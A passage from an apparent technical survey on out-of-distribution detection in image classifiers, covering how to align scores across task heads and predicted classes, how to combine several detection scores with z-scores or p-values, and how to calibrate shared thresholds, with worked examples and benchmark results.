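Retraining sometimes recovers more detection performance than TOOD does. BER, a method that fine-tunes the network for ten epochs to separate ID and OOD energies, reached an AUROC of 73.5% with iCaRL on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.5% for TOOD. With BiC, BER reached 69.5% and TOOD reached 71.6%. The BER figures come from one run each.

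### Choosing the right head

The highest score also selects the head that answers, so poor alignment can reduce accuracy even if every input is ID. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They give each task its own head with an extra "unknown" class and choose the head that assigns this class the lowest probability. The first head has no examples of the unknown class when it learns its task, because no other tasks exist yet. Its unknown probability collapsed to zero for every input, so the system always chose it. With CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the system chose the right head 10% of the time, no better than chance.

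Zhou and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning all the heads together on stored images from every task. For each head, images from the other nine tasks served as examples of the unknown class. The system then chose the right head 72.8% of the time. Fine-tuning changes the heads themselves, whereas a mean shift only moves their scores.

The choice of score also matters without the unknown class. Zhou and colleagues found the right head 57.2% of the time with the MSP and 60.8% with either the max logit or the energy score. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, found a similar difference in overall accuracy, which averaged 63.6% over five benchmarks when they chose the task by MSP and 69.0% when they used the max logit or the energy score.

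The MSP is probably weaker here because each head computes it over only its own classes, and it doesn't reflect how low the logits are when none of those classes fits. With DER on CIFAR-10, where the MSP did well, a single softmax covered the classes of all tasks.

#### Learning a scale and shift for each task

The method that Lin, Shao and colleagues propose, TPL, trains a model for each task within a shared network. They point out that even if each model recognizes its own inputs perfectly, the system can choose the wrong one when the sizes of their outputs differ. They therefore give each task t two learned numbers, a scale aₜ and a shift bₜ:

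calibrated output = aₜ × (class probability within the task × task score) + bₜ.

They fit both numbers on stored images from all tasks by minimizing the usual classification loss. As printed, the loss takes the logarithm of the calibrated output directly, so raising every shift would lower the loss without limit. An implementation has to normalize the outputs across all classes before taking the logarithm, for instance with a softmax.

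Adding the same constant to every shift leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the fit determines the tasks' levels only relative to each other. This is enough to choose a task, but flagging OOD inputs would still require setting a threshold on the calibrated outputs.

Lin, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this calibration has little effect in their system. Other parts of TPL may already leave few differences in level for it to correct. TPL protects the parts of the network that earlier tasks rely on, so those tasks' scores should drift less. It trains each new model with stored images from earlier tasks as an extra class, which teaches the model to reject them. It also divides each task's max logit by that task's mean on its training data.

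#### When alignment does not improve the choice

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, directly tested whether differences in the level and spread of heads' scores lead to the wrong head being chosen. For each task, their vision transformer learns a small update to a shared network and a new head, while earlier heads stay fixed. Knowing the correct task would have fixed about 80% of the model's errors, so most errors came from choosing the wrong head.

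They replaced each head's max logit with its z-score, using the mean and standard deviation on that head's own training data. The change in accuracy was:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +0.35 points |
| ImageNet-A | −0.02 points |
| ImageNet-R | −0.79 points |
| CUB-200 | −0.54 points |
| OmniBenchmark | +0.11 points |

Matching the scores on ID inputs therefore did not solve the problem. A head trained only on its own classes was not trained to give low scores to other tasks' images, and the mean and standard deviation behind its z-score come only from its own images, so they don't measure how it scores the others. These statistics may also have been out of date, because the shared network kept changing after each head finished training. TOOD avoids outdated statistics by measuring every task again with the current network.

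Xu and colleagues add information about whether an input resembles each task's training data. They first weaken the influence of feature directions that a task's own images rarely use. Then they adjust the head's max logit based on how much of the input lies outside the task's usual directions and how similar the input is to the nearest class average.

Both of the method's adjustments have the form σₜ × tanh(evidence), where σₜ is the standard deviation of the head's max logit on its own training data. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, neither adjustment can move the score by more than σₜ. The full method computes both from the original network as well as the adapted one, so the four adjustments together can move the score by up to 4σₜ. That is 2 points for a head with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 8 points for one with a standard deviation of 2.

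The full method raised accuracy by 3.6 to 10.9 points on the five datasets. Those tests contained only known classes, so they don't show whether the adjusted score would also flag OOD inputs well.

### Predicted classes as heads

The same problem can occur within a single classifier, because some classes usually get higher logits than others. This matters in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or building. A self-driving car needs to detect pixels that belong to none of these classes, such as those of a dog on the road.

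*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that typical max logits differ greatly between predicted classes. Suppose the pixels a network labels as road have a mean max logit of 14 and those it labels as train have a mean of 7, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the network labels a dog pixel as road with a max logit of 9, that pixel scores higher than an average train pixel. The paper converts each max logit to a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the max logit over training pixels that the network assigns to the same class. The dog pixel then scores −2.5 and the train pixel scores 0.

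TOOD corrects the scores before taking the maximum, so it can change which task supplies the highest score. Jung and colleagues correct the score only after the network has chosen a class, so their correction can change whether the detector flags a pixel but not the predicted class. Their correction is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each predicted class.

Standardizing the max logit raised AUROC from 92.0% to 96.5% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a benchmark of real obstacles on roads. The share of ordinary pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of obstacle pixels (the paper's FPR95, with OOD as the positive class) fell from 38.1% to 15.5%. Standardizing added less than a millisecond to the running time of about 60 milliseconds per image.

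Aligned scores can also be averaged across neighboring pixels, while averaging raw scores mixes values that mean different things for different classes. Jung and colleagues replace scores at the boundaries between predicted classes with averages from nearby pixels, then smooth the whole image. These steps increased the share of ordinary pixels flagged by 2.6 percentage points with raw max logits, but reduced it by 0.9 points with standardized ones.

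They also measured how much detection degraded ordinary segmentation on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, at a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels. With no detector, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class was 80.3%. It fell to 26.2% with raw max logits but only to 68.7% with their full method.

Newer methods detect such obstacles much better. The full method of Jung and colleagues had an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 36.6% on the Lost & Found validation images. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.0% on Lost & Found for a method that also uses text prompts describing OOD objects.

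## When several scores are combined for the same input

Taking the highest score suits heads that split the classes between them, because only one head should give an ID input a high score. Other detectors compute several scores that should all be high for an ID input, such as an energy score and a measure of similarity to the training data. Combining them can detect OOD inputs that one score would miss, but the result depends on how much weight each score gets.

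### Adding standardized scores

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) adds a second score to the energy score. The method splits an input's feature vector into a part along the class vector of the predicted class and a remainder. The remainders of training images from the same class tend to point in a similar direction. The second score is the cosine of the angle between the input's remainder and the average direction of the remainders for the predicted class.

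The energy score typically lies between 5 and 30, while a cosine lies between −1 and 1. Suppose ID energy scores have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, and ID cosines have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Consider two inputs:

| Input | Energy score | Cosine | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 0.1 | 16.1 | −3.67 |
| Q | 14 | 0.5 | 14.5 | −0.33 |

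P's cosine is four standard deviations below the ID mean, while nothing about Q is unusual. The raw sum still ranks P as more likely to be ID than Q, because a difference of 2 in energy outweighs a difference of 0.4 in cosine.

The raw sum wastes nearly all of the second score. Suppose OOD inputs average two standard deviations lower than ID inputs on both scores, and the scores vary independently with normal distributions:

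| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Raw sum | 92.8% | 33.7% |
| Sum of z-scores | 97.7% | 11.8% |

Only the division by the standard deviation affects the ranking.

CORE adds the two z-scores with equal weights. Yang and colleagues tested it on two CIFAR-100 classifiers and three ImageNet classifiers, each with eight OOD datasets. The average AUROCs were:

| Network | Energy alone | Cosine alone | CORE |
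|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

The sum beat both of its parts on every network and had the highest average AUROC of the 17 detectors compared. Its average FPR95 was 59.2%, down from 66.3% with energy alone but slightly worse than the 58.7% of ComboOOD, which adds two distance scores. CORE also needs little data. On ImageNet, using all the training images instead of about 13 per class raised AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

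When the two z-scores are summed, a +2 on one cancels a −2 on the other. The sum therefore does not always flag an input when either score is unusually low, although Yang and colleagues say it works like a logical "or" that does. The minimum of the two z-scores would be a true "or". They tried a smoothed minimum, which had an average AUROC of 83.8%, about a point worse than the sum. The maximum, which accepts an input if either score is high, reached 82.7%.

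They also argue that the two scores fail independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. But the energy score uses the logits of all classes, and the other class vectors need not be perpendicular to the remainder. The correlations between the scores were 0.30 and 0.40 in two tests, which is low but not zero.

### A second score at a fixed weight

Equal weights are not always the safest choice. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, give the added score half the weight of the original one:

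combined score = z-score of the original score + 0.5 × z-score of the added score.

The added score is designed for near OOD inputs. It uses a trained sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each feature vector with a few directions from a large dictionary. For each class, the score uses the 16 directions that are most active. It measures how far an input lies from the typical position of its predicted class along those directions, relative to that class's spread.

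They fixed the weight of 0.5 in advance and used it for 18 detectors on seven ImageNet classifiers. Near OOD AUROC improved in all 126 combinations. The results for the MSP and the energy score on three of the networks were:

| Network and original score | Near OOD, alone | Near OOD, combined | Far OOD, alone | Far OOD, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 76.0% | 79.3% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
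| ResNet-50, energy | 75.9% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| ViT-B/16, MSP | 73.5% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| ViT-B/16, energy | 62.4% | 73.3% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| Swin-T, MSP | 76.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
| Swin-T, energy | 73.2% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 86.3% |

The largest gain in the table is nearly 11 points, for energy on the ViT-B/16, but it only brings energy up to plain MSP on that network. Starting with the right score can therefore matter as much as adding a second one.

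The best weight depended on the model and on whether the OOD data was near or far. When Shin and Kim varied the weight for one strong detector, near OOD performance leveled off at a weight of about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but kept rising on ResNet-50. Far OOD performance typically peaked at about 0.25 and then declined.

### Weights that depend on the input

TriScore, the detector that Gursoy and Mansard built, changes the weights for each input. It combines three scores, and for all of them a higher value means more likely OOD:

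- **Energy:** the free energy, after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data.
- **Boundary:** how small a change in the features would erase the top logit's lead over its closest competitors.
- **Consistency:** how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped.

TriScore converts each score to a z-score and measures how far it exceeds a cutoff, which is the 90th percentile of ID scores for energy and the 70th for the other two. If the excess is rⱼ, or zero for a score below its cutoff, the weight of score j is

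wⱼ = exp(rⱼ/0.6) / (exp(r₁/0.6) + exp(r₂/0.6) + exp(r₃/0.6)).

Suppose an input has z-scores of 0.5, 3 and 0, and the ID scores are normal, so the cutoffs are 1.28, 0.52 and 0.52. Only the boundary score (the second) exceeds its cutoff, by 2.48, so TriScore gives it 97% of the weight. The combined score is 2.91, while a plain average would be 1.17. An input with z-scores of 1.2 on all three gets 1.2 under either method. TriScore therefore rates the first input as far more suspicious than the second, while the plain average rates them about the same.

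Gursoy and Mansard compared the two methods on four ImageNet classifiers, using ordinary OOD datasets and ImageNet images altered to fool the classifier. The average AUROCs were:

| Combination | Ordinary OOD data | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 80.8% | 61.0% |
| Average of energy and boundary | 81.9% | 64.0% |
| Average of all three | 82.9% | 61.9% |
| TriScore | 82.7% | 65.8% |

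The varying weights made almost no difference on ordinary OOD data. On altered images, adding the consistency score to the plain average lowered AUROC by 2.1 points, but combining all three scores with TriScore's weights gave the best result of any combination.

It is less certain that combining the scores helped on ordinary OOD data. The boundary score alone has an AUROC of 76.8% in this comparison but 84.5% in another table in the paper, which is higher than any of the combinations. GEN, the entropy score that needs only the classifier's usual outputs, averaged 86.2% on the same data. TriScore requires three forward passes and three partial backward passes for each image, which is hard to justify unless altered images are the main concern. Even then, an attacker who knows about TriScore can evade it.

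### Combining p-values

A combination can also start from p-values, which correct for the whole shape of each score's ID distribution. For k p-values p₁, …, p_k, where a low value is suspicious, four common methods are:

- **Fisher:** X = −2 × (log p₁ + … + log p_k). The combined p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2k degrees of freedom is at least X. For two p-values, this equals p₁p₂ × (1 − log(p₁p₂)).
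- **Stouffer:** convert each p-value to the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of values below it, add these points and divide by √k. The combined p-value is the share of a standard normal distribution below the result.
- **Simes:** sort the p-values from smallest to largest, multiply the first by k, the second by k/2, the third by k/3 and so on, and take the smallest product.
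- **Minimum:** 1 − (1 − smallest p-value)ᵏ.

If the p-values are 0.04 and 0.10, their product is 0.004, and Fisher's method gives 0.004 × (1 + 5.52) = 0.026. Two moderately suspicious scores together are more suspicious than either one alone. The other methods can give very different answers:

| p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Simes | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
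| 0.001 and 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Ten of 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| One of 0.001, nine of 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Fisher and Stouffer are sensitive to weak evidence spread over many scores, as in the third row, while Simes and the minimum are sensitive to strong evidence in a single score, as in the fourth. Fisher and Stouffer differ mainly in the effect of a high p-value. A value of 0.99 adds almost nothing to Fisher's sum, but in Stouffer's it cancels much of the evidence from the other score.

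If every score is normally distributed on ID data, Stouffer's method ranks inputs exactly as a sum of z-scores does, so CORE's sum is close to Stouffer's method. If the distributions are skewed, the two can rank inputs differently.

Fisher's method also needs p-values above zero, because a single zero makes X infinite regardless of the other scores. Conformal p-values are never zero.

### The cost of dependence

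The Fisher, Stouffer and minimum formulas assume that the p-values of an in-distribution (ID) input are independent. Scores from the same classifier are rarely independent, because an unusual but in-distribution photograph can lower several of them at once.

The extreme case is counting the same score twice. A p-value of 0.04 should stay 0.04, because the second copy adds no evidence, but Fisher's method turns it into 0.012. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the method flags an input when the product of the two p-values is at most 0.0087. Two identical p-values meet this condition whenever each is at most 0.093, so the actual false-alarm rate is 9.3%.

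| Method | 0.04 counted twice | Actual false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.012 | 9.3% |
| Stouffer | 0.007 | 12.2% |
| Simes | 0.04 | 5.0% |
| Minimum | 0.078 | 2.5% |

The error grows with the number of copies. With 14 copies of one score, Fisher's method would flag 23% of ID inputs.

Dadalto and colleagues correct Fisher's method with Brown's formula, which uses the mean and variance of X on ID data. They divide X by c = variance/(2 × mean) and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2 × mean²/variance degrees of freedom. For the score counted twice, the mean is 4 and the variance is 16, so c and the degrees of freedom are both 2, and the combined p-value is 0.04 again. In general, the correction is approximate. It does not change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC stays the same.

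Their formula for Stouffer's method omits the division by √k, although they state that the result has a standard normal distribution. The omission also leaves AUROC unchanged, but with 14 independent scores, a nominal 5% threshold would flag 33% of ID inputs. Their corrected version, which follows Hartung's method, divides by the right amount.

### Recalibrating the combined score

A simpler remedy is to treat the combined score as a new score and calibrate it again:

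1. Use one set of ID inputs to compute the z-scores or p-values of each component.
2. Fix the formula that combines them.
3. Apply the formula to a second, held-out set of ID inputs.
4. Set the threshold on these combined scores, or convert them to conformal p-values.

Recalibrating the combined value on held-out ID inputs works for any kind of dependence between the scores, because new ID inputs have the same dependence. If counting one score twice gives a combined value of 0.012 for a new input, about 4% of held-out ID inputs will have a combined value at least that low, so the recalibrated p-value is about 0.04. The drawback is that ID data is needed both to calibrate the individual scores and to recalibrate their combination.

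Weighted sums need the same step. If CORE's two z-scores are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 on ID inputs. If their correlation is 0.4, the standard deviation is 1.67, so a threshold that assumes independence would flag too many ID inputs.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses recalibration in a detector based on goodness-of-fit testing, which checks whether data follow an expected distribution. A reversible network is trained to turn ID images into noise whose values should be independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests the distribution, and another tests for regular patterns that would reveal dependence.

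The detector converts each statistic to its quantile among ID images and takes the higher one, which is equivalent to taking the smaller p-value. This maximum is not itself a quantile. If the statistics were independent, it would exceed 0.95 for 9.75% of ID images rather than 5%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore calibrate the combined score on ID data and prove that this controls the false-alarm rate. The guarantee holds even if the network models the ID images imperfectly, although a poor model will miss more OOD images.

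The maximum also detected OOD images better than the alternative tested, which estimates the density of each statistic among ID images and adds the log densities. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AUROC on SVHN was 94.6% for the maximum and 91.5% for the sum. On the face dataset CelebA, it was 67.1% for the maximum and 61.5% for the sum. This may be because a statistic's density is low at both ends of its range, so the sum also penalizes images whose noise fits the expected distribution unusually well.

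Recalibration cannot separate inputs that the component p-values no longer distinguish. In the SVHN test, 18 images tied at the highest possible score, and some of them were in-distribution images with large plain backgrounds.

### Combining channels and layers

A single network can supply thousands of scores if each of its channels counts as one. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, combine them in stages:

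1. Take the highest activation in each channel and convert it to a p-value, treating both unusually high and unusually low values as suspicious.
2. Combine the channels of each layer by Simes's method and convert the result to a p-value for the layer.
3. Combine the layers by Fisher's method.
4. Convert the result to a final p-value using held-out ID images.

Converting each layer's result to a p-value prevents layers with many channels from dominating. The first three stages can use the training images because the last stage corrects the false-alarm rate. Dadalto and colleagues object that the design does not account for correlation between the tests. Correlation can make the combination less effective, but the final calibration prevents it from causing extra false alarms.

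Haroush and colleagues tested several designs on 18 combinations of a network, an ID dataset and an OOD dataset, all with small images. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ID images, the average share of OOD images detected was:

| Channels | Layers | OOD images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% |

The MSP detected 46.7%. The advantage of Fisher's method across layers suggests that OOD images look somewhat unusual in many layers. The result depends on using several layers, since the best single layer near the end of the network detected only 64.7%.

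Haroush and colleagues give two possible reasons for the advantage of Simes across channels. Either only a few channels carry the evidence, or the channels are so strongly correlated that Fisher's sum is uninformative. Correlation seems more likely, because in another of their tests the method still detected 95.2% of OOD images with a random 10% of the channels, which would be unlikely if only a few channels mattered.

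Correlation between layers can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, the method detected 89.7% of OOD images on a ResNet but 83.7% on a DenseNet. A DenseNet passes the outputs of earlier layers directly to later ones, so its layers are more strongly correlated. Fisher's statistic then varies more among ID images, so the threshold has to be looser.

The benchmark figures use p-values calculated only from training images, for comparability with other methods, so the false-alarm guarantee does not cover them. Haroush and colleagues report that detection hardly changes when the p-values come from a proper held-out set.

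The p-values also refer to the predicted class, so the test may flag an ID image that the classifier gets wrong. At a nominal rate α, the guaranteed limit on false alarms is

α × accuracy + (1 − accuracy).

With α = 5%, the limit is 9.75% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 24% for one with 80% accuracy. A detector can restore the 5% limit by computing a p-value for every class and using the highest.

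### Combining fourteen detectors

Dadalto and colleagues applied the same methods to 14 different detectors, including the MSP and the energy score. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUROCs over eight OOD datasets were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8% |
| Stouffer | 89.6% |
| Average of z-scores | 89.3% |
| Simes | 89.2% |
| Minimum p-value | 88.5% |
| Best single detector | 88.4% |
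| Energy score | 85.0% |
| MSP | 83.5% |

Combining scores matters more than which formula is used to combine them. Averaging z-scores is 0.9 points better than using the best single detector, and Fisher's method adds only another 0.5. These figures understate the benefit, because someone building a system without OOD data would not know which single detector is best.

The formulas differ more on individual datasets. On Textures, where three single detectors exceeded 97%, the minimum reached 97.2% and Fisher's method 96.4%. The minimum needs only one strong detector, while Fisher's method also includes the weaker ones. On SSB-hard, a difficult near OOD dataset, Fisher's method reached 75.8%, below the best single detector's 78.2%.

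### Which scores are worth adding

Whether another score helps depends on how good it is and how strongly it is correlated with the first. Suppose the first score separates ID from OOD inputs by two standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%. If the scores are normal and have the same spread and correlation among ID and OOD inputs, adding the z-score of a second score has the following effect:

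| Second score | AUROC, equal weights | AUROC, second weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Equally good, correlation 0.75 | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Useless and independent | 84.1% | 89.7% |

A weight of 0.5 loses little performance when the second score is good and avoids most of the harm when it is useless. Under these assumptions, a small positive weight helps only if the second score's separation is greater than the correlation times the first score's separation. For example, if the correlation is 0.75 and the first score separates the groups by 2 standard deviations, the second must separate them by more than 1.5.

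CORE adds two scores that fail on different inputs. On the WideResNet, both were weak alone, with AUROCs of 77.2% and 76.3%, but their sum reached 80.8%. Some OOD images produced high logits but had a remainder that pointed in the wrong direction, and others did the reverse.

Yang and colleagues give NNGuide as an example of combining redundant scores. It multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to its nearest training examples. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, these two signals had a correlation of 0.75, and NNGuide's AUROC was 81.5%, the same as for a nearest-neighbor score alone. But redundancy depends on the network. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, NNGuide reached 85.9%, compared with 82.0% for the energy score and 73.0% for the nearest-neighbor score.

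Shin and Kim's ablation shows what a weak score does. They started with MDS++, a detector that measures distances between normalized features, and added their second score at a weight of 0.5. They then replaced its 16 selected directions with random ones. The near OOD AUROCs were:

| Network | MDS++ alone | With selected directions | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% | 81.2% | 79.6% |
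| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Swin-T | 78.9% | 80.9% | 78.5% |

The random version was slightly worse than adding nothing. The selected directions can also be the weak component on some data. On Textures, the second score alone had an AUROC of only about 74% to 78% on the two transformers. Adding it improved nine of the 18 detectors and worsened the other nine by at most 1.8 points.

They also checked whether adding any second detector would help as much. On ResNet-50, adding their score raised near-OOD AUROC by 4.8 points on average, while adding one of six strong existing detectors raised it by 1.9 points.

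A score's average performance poorly predicts how useful it will be in a combination. Dadalto and colleagues tested every subset of their 14 detectors, and the best group of four reached an AUROC of 91.4%, compared with 89.8% for all 14. That group included GradNorm, a gradient-based score with the second-lowest average of the 14. Removing the worst detector from a group did not always improve the results.

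Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, searched for good combinations among 28 scores. They compared four ways of merging scores, from a majority vote to models of the scores' joint distribution. Using more than four scores did not seem to improve AUROC and sometimes lowered it. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, the best combination raised near OOD AUROC from 83.8% to 88.3%. With CIFAR-10, the best combination reached 91.1%, compared with 90.7% for the best single score, and some of the pairs that looked best in validation did worse than that single score.

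Novello and colleagues chose these combinations using half of each OOD dataset and tested them on the other half, so the gains apply to kinds of OOD data that the builder already has. When they chose combinations using a separate auxiliary OOD dataset, many balanced near and far OOD detection better than any single score. Auxiliary data is therefore a reasonable substitute when no examples of the expected OOD inputs are available.

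## Setting, testing and maintaining the shared threshold

A combined detector has two kinds of settings: the alignment of each component's scores and the threshold on the final score. Each kind needs its own ID data, and so does the test of the finished system. The procedure is:

1. Collect ID data that played no part in training any component, and divide it at random into three parts. Keep related inputs together, such as frames of one video or scans of one patient, so that near-copies don't end up in different parts.
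2. Run the first part through the system. Fit each component's alignment to the scores of the inputs that it will actually handle, then leave the alignment alone.
3. Run the complete system on the second part, including any routing, maximum or combination formula, so that each input gets one final score. For n scores and a false-alarm rate of α, set the threshold at the score whose rank from the bottom is α × (n + 1), rounded down. With 1,000 scores and a rate of 5%, this is the 50th lowest. Flag anything below it.
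4. Measure ID acceptance on the third part. Measure OOD acceptance on OOD data that did not influence any earlier choice.

A poor alignment does limited damage under this procedure. It moves false alarms from one component to another, but step 3 still sets the overall rate correctly. Bomatter and colleagues split their calibration data in the same way and give a limit on the error. With two statistics and n calibration images divided equally, the true false-alarm rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

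α + 4√(log(4/δ)/n) + √(log(2/δ)/n).

With α and δ both at 5% and 5,000 images, the size of the paper's CIFAR-10 validation set, the limit is 19.6%. Most of the excess over α comes from the first square root, which covers errors in the alignment. This term is unnecessary if the final scores have no ties, because the first half of the data fixes the formula for the combined score and the second half is then used to measure that score directly, even if the alignment is poor. Without the term, the limit is 7.7%.

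### When the same data serve twice

A threshold can fail badly when it is chosen on the same data that defined the score. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove false alarms from a cough detector by measuring how far each sound's features lie from those of correctly detected coughs. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature varies and how the features are correlated. They estimated both from the coughs in a validation set, then chose the best distance threshold on the same coughs. On the test set, recall fell from 71.1% to 21.3%, and F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0% to 34.3%. The average distance of a correctly detected cough was 30.8 in the validation set and 44.7 in the test set.

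They group this result with settings that fail to carry over between datasets, but reusing the reference inputs can by itself produce a gap this large. If we fit the distance for d features to n reference inputs, the average squared distance of those inputs is about d. For new inputs from the same normal distribution, it is about d × n/(n − d). With 1,000 features and 2,000 reference inputs, typical distances are 32 for the reference inputs and 45 for new ones, even though both come from the same distribution.

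The harm from reusing data depends on how many quantities must be estimated from it. It is minor for a simple alignment such as a z-score, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. If both are estimated from 100 normally distributed scores, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes about 5.2% on new inputs. The harm is serious for a distance in a large feature space, which requires many more estimates.

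Results on OOD test data can also look too good if the same data was used to choose the design. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all accept 30% of OOD inputs, and a builder tests each on a separate sample of 1,000. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will average 2.7 percentage points below the true rate. Testing every version on the same sample reduces this error, but the chosen version may still work better on that OOD dataset than on others. Shah avoided both problems by setting the energy margins with 400 images from ImageNet-O and testing on cars, textures and flowers, which had no role in training or validation.

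### How many calibration inputs are enough

The threshold depends on which ID inputs happen to be in the calibration set, so the true ID acceptance rate varies around its target. At a target of 95%, its standard deviation is approximately √(0.95 × 0.05/n):

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation | Range that covers 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 90.1% to 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 93.6% to 96.3% |
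| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 94.6% to 95.4% |

A total of 1,000 may be plenty for the whole system and too few for one component. If an exit handles 3% of inputs, only 30 of the 1,000 reach it. The precision of its own acceptance rate then depends on how much the builder estimates from those 30 scores. If the scores are normal, the standard deviations are:

- 4.0 points if the exit's 5th percentile comes directly from its 30 scores
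- 2.9 points if its mean and standard deviation come from them
- 1.9 points if only its mean comes from them, and the standard deviation comes from other exits with the same spread

Pooling the spread across components is therefore worthwhile if their histograms have similar widths. If they don't, pooling can add more error than it removes.

The means can borrow strength too. A shrunken mean is a weighted average:

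(n × component's own mean + k × average of all components' means) / (n + k).

Here n is the component's number of calibration inputs, and k is the variance of scores within a component divided by the variance of the true means between components. If scores within a component have a standard deviation of 2 and the true means of different components have a standard deviation of 0.5, then k is 16. For a component with 10 inputs, its own mean gets a weight of 38%, which reduces the typical error of the estimated mean from 0.63 to 0.39. For a component with 1,000 inputs, the weight is 98%, so the estimate hardly changes.

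Shrinking works best when the components are the predicted classes of one classifier, because there are many of them and their levels are often similar. It helps little with separately trained models, because their levels may differ so much that k is close to zero, and two or three models are too few to estimate k.

Li and colleagues, who use one diffusion model for several image domains, fitted z-scores to small samples of 80 to 150 images per domain. On other ID images, the aligned scores had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.86 for CIFAR-10, and −0.12 and 1.06 for SVHN. If the scores are normal, a shared threshold meant to flag 5% would flag 3.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 4.8% of SVHN images. Alignment made little difference for this pair because the raw scores were already similar. A raw threshold that flags 5% of CIFAR-10 images would flag 3.1% of SVHN images.

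### Several chances to reject the same input

Some systems can reject an input at more than one stage, as in MOOD's greedy rule. If five stages each reject 5% of ID inputs independently, they reject 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% in total. The total is 5% if all five reject the same inputs and 25% if no two reject the same one. The same arithmetic applies to a system that checks five camera frames of an object and raises an alarm if any frame looks unusual.

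The simplest correction divides the target by the number of stages. Five stages that each reject 1% can't reject more than 5% in total, however much their rejections overlap. If the stages are independent, this is only slightly stricter than necessary, since each could reject 1.02% and keep the total at 5%. But if all five reject the same inputs, the total is only 1%, and the detector misses OOD inputs that it could have caught.

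Measuring the overlap avoids this loss. The builder converts each stage's score to a p-value, runs the second part of the ID data through the system, and records the lowest p-value that each input receives at the stages it reaches. The 5th percentile of these lowest values is the cutoff for every stage. This cutoff is about 1% if the stages are independent and 5% if they are identical. Cutoffs near 1% require more ID data to compute the p-values, because only about 10 of 1,000 ID scores lie below that point.

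The stages also don't need equal shares of the false alarms. You can set the cutoffs to give 0.2% false alarms at a weak early exit and 2% at a strong later one, as long as the shares add up to the target.

A detector can also collect all the scores before making a single decision. Li and colleagues treat each layer of a network as a separate detector and compare five ways of doing this. With nearest-neighbor distances on CIFAR-10, combining the layers by Fisher's method reduced average FPR95 from 24.09% for the last layer alone to 7.47%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, another of the five, allows for any dependence between layers by dividing the cutoffs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m layers, or 2.28 for five. The decision rule printed in the paper omits this factor, so an implementation needs to add it.

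### Checks that expose a mismatch

Overall figures can look normal while one component fails completely. Suppose a component handles 5% of inputs and its scores all fall below those of the other components. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs overall will then reject every ID input from this component and none from the others. Pooled AUROC would still look fairly normal. If every component has an AUROC of 98% on its own inputs, the pooled figure is 93.4%, because fewer than 5% of all pairs compare an ID input from the faulty component with an OOD input from another.

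Four checks on the test data can reveal such faults:

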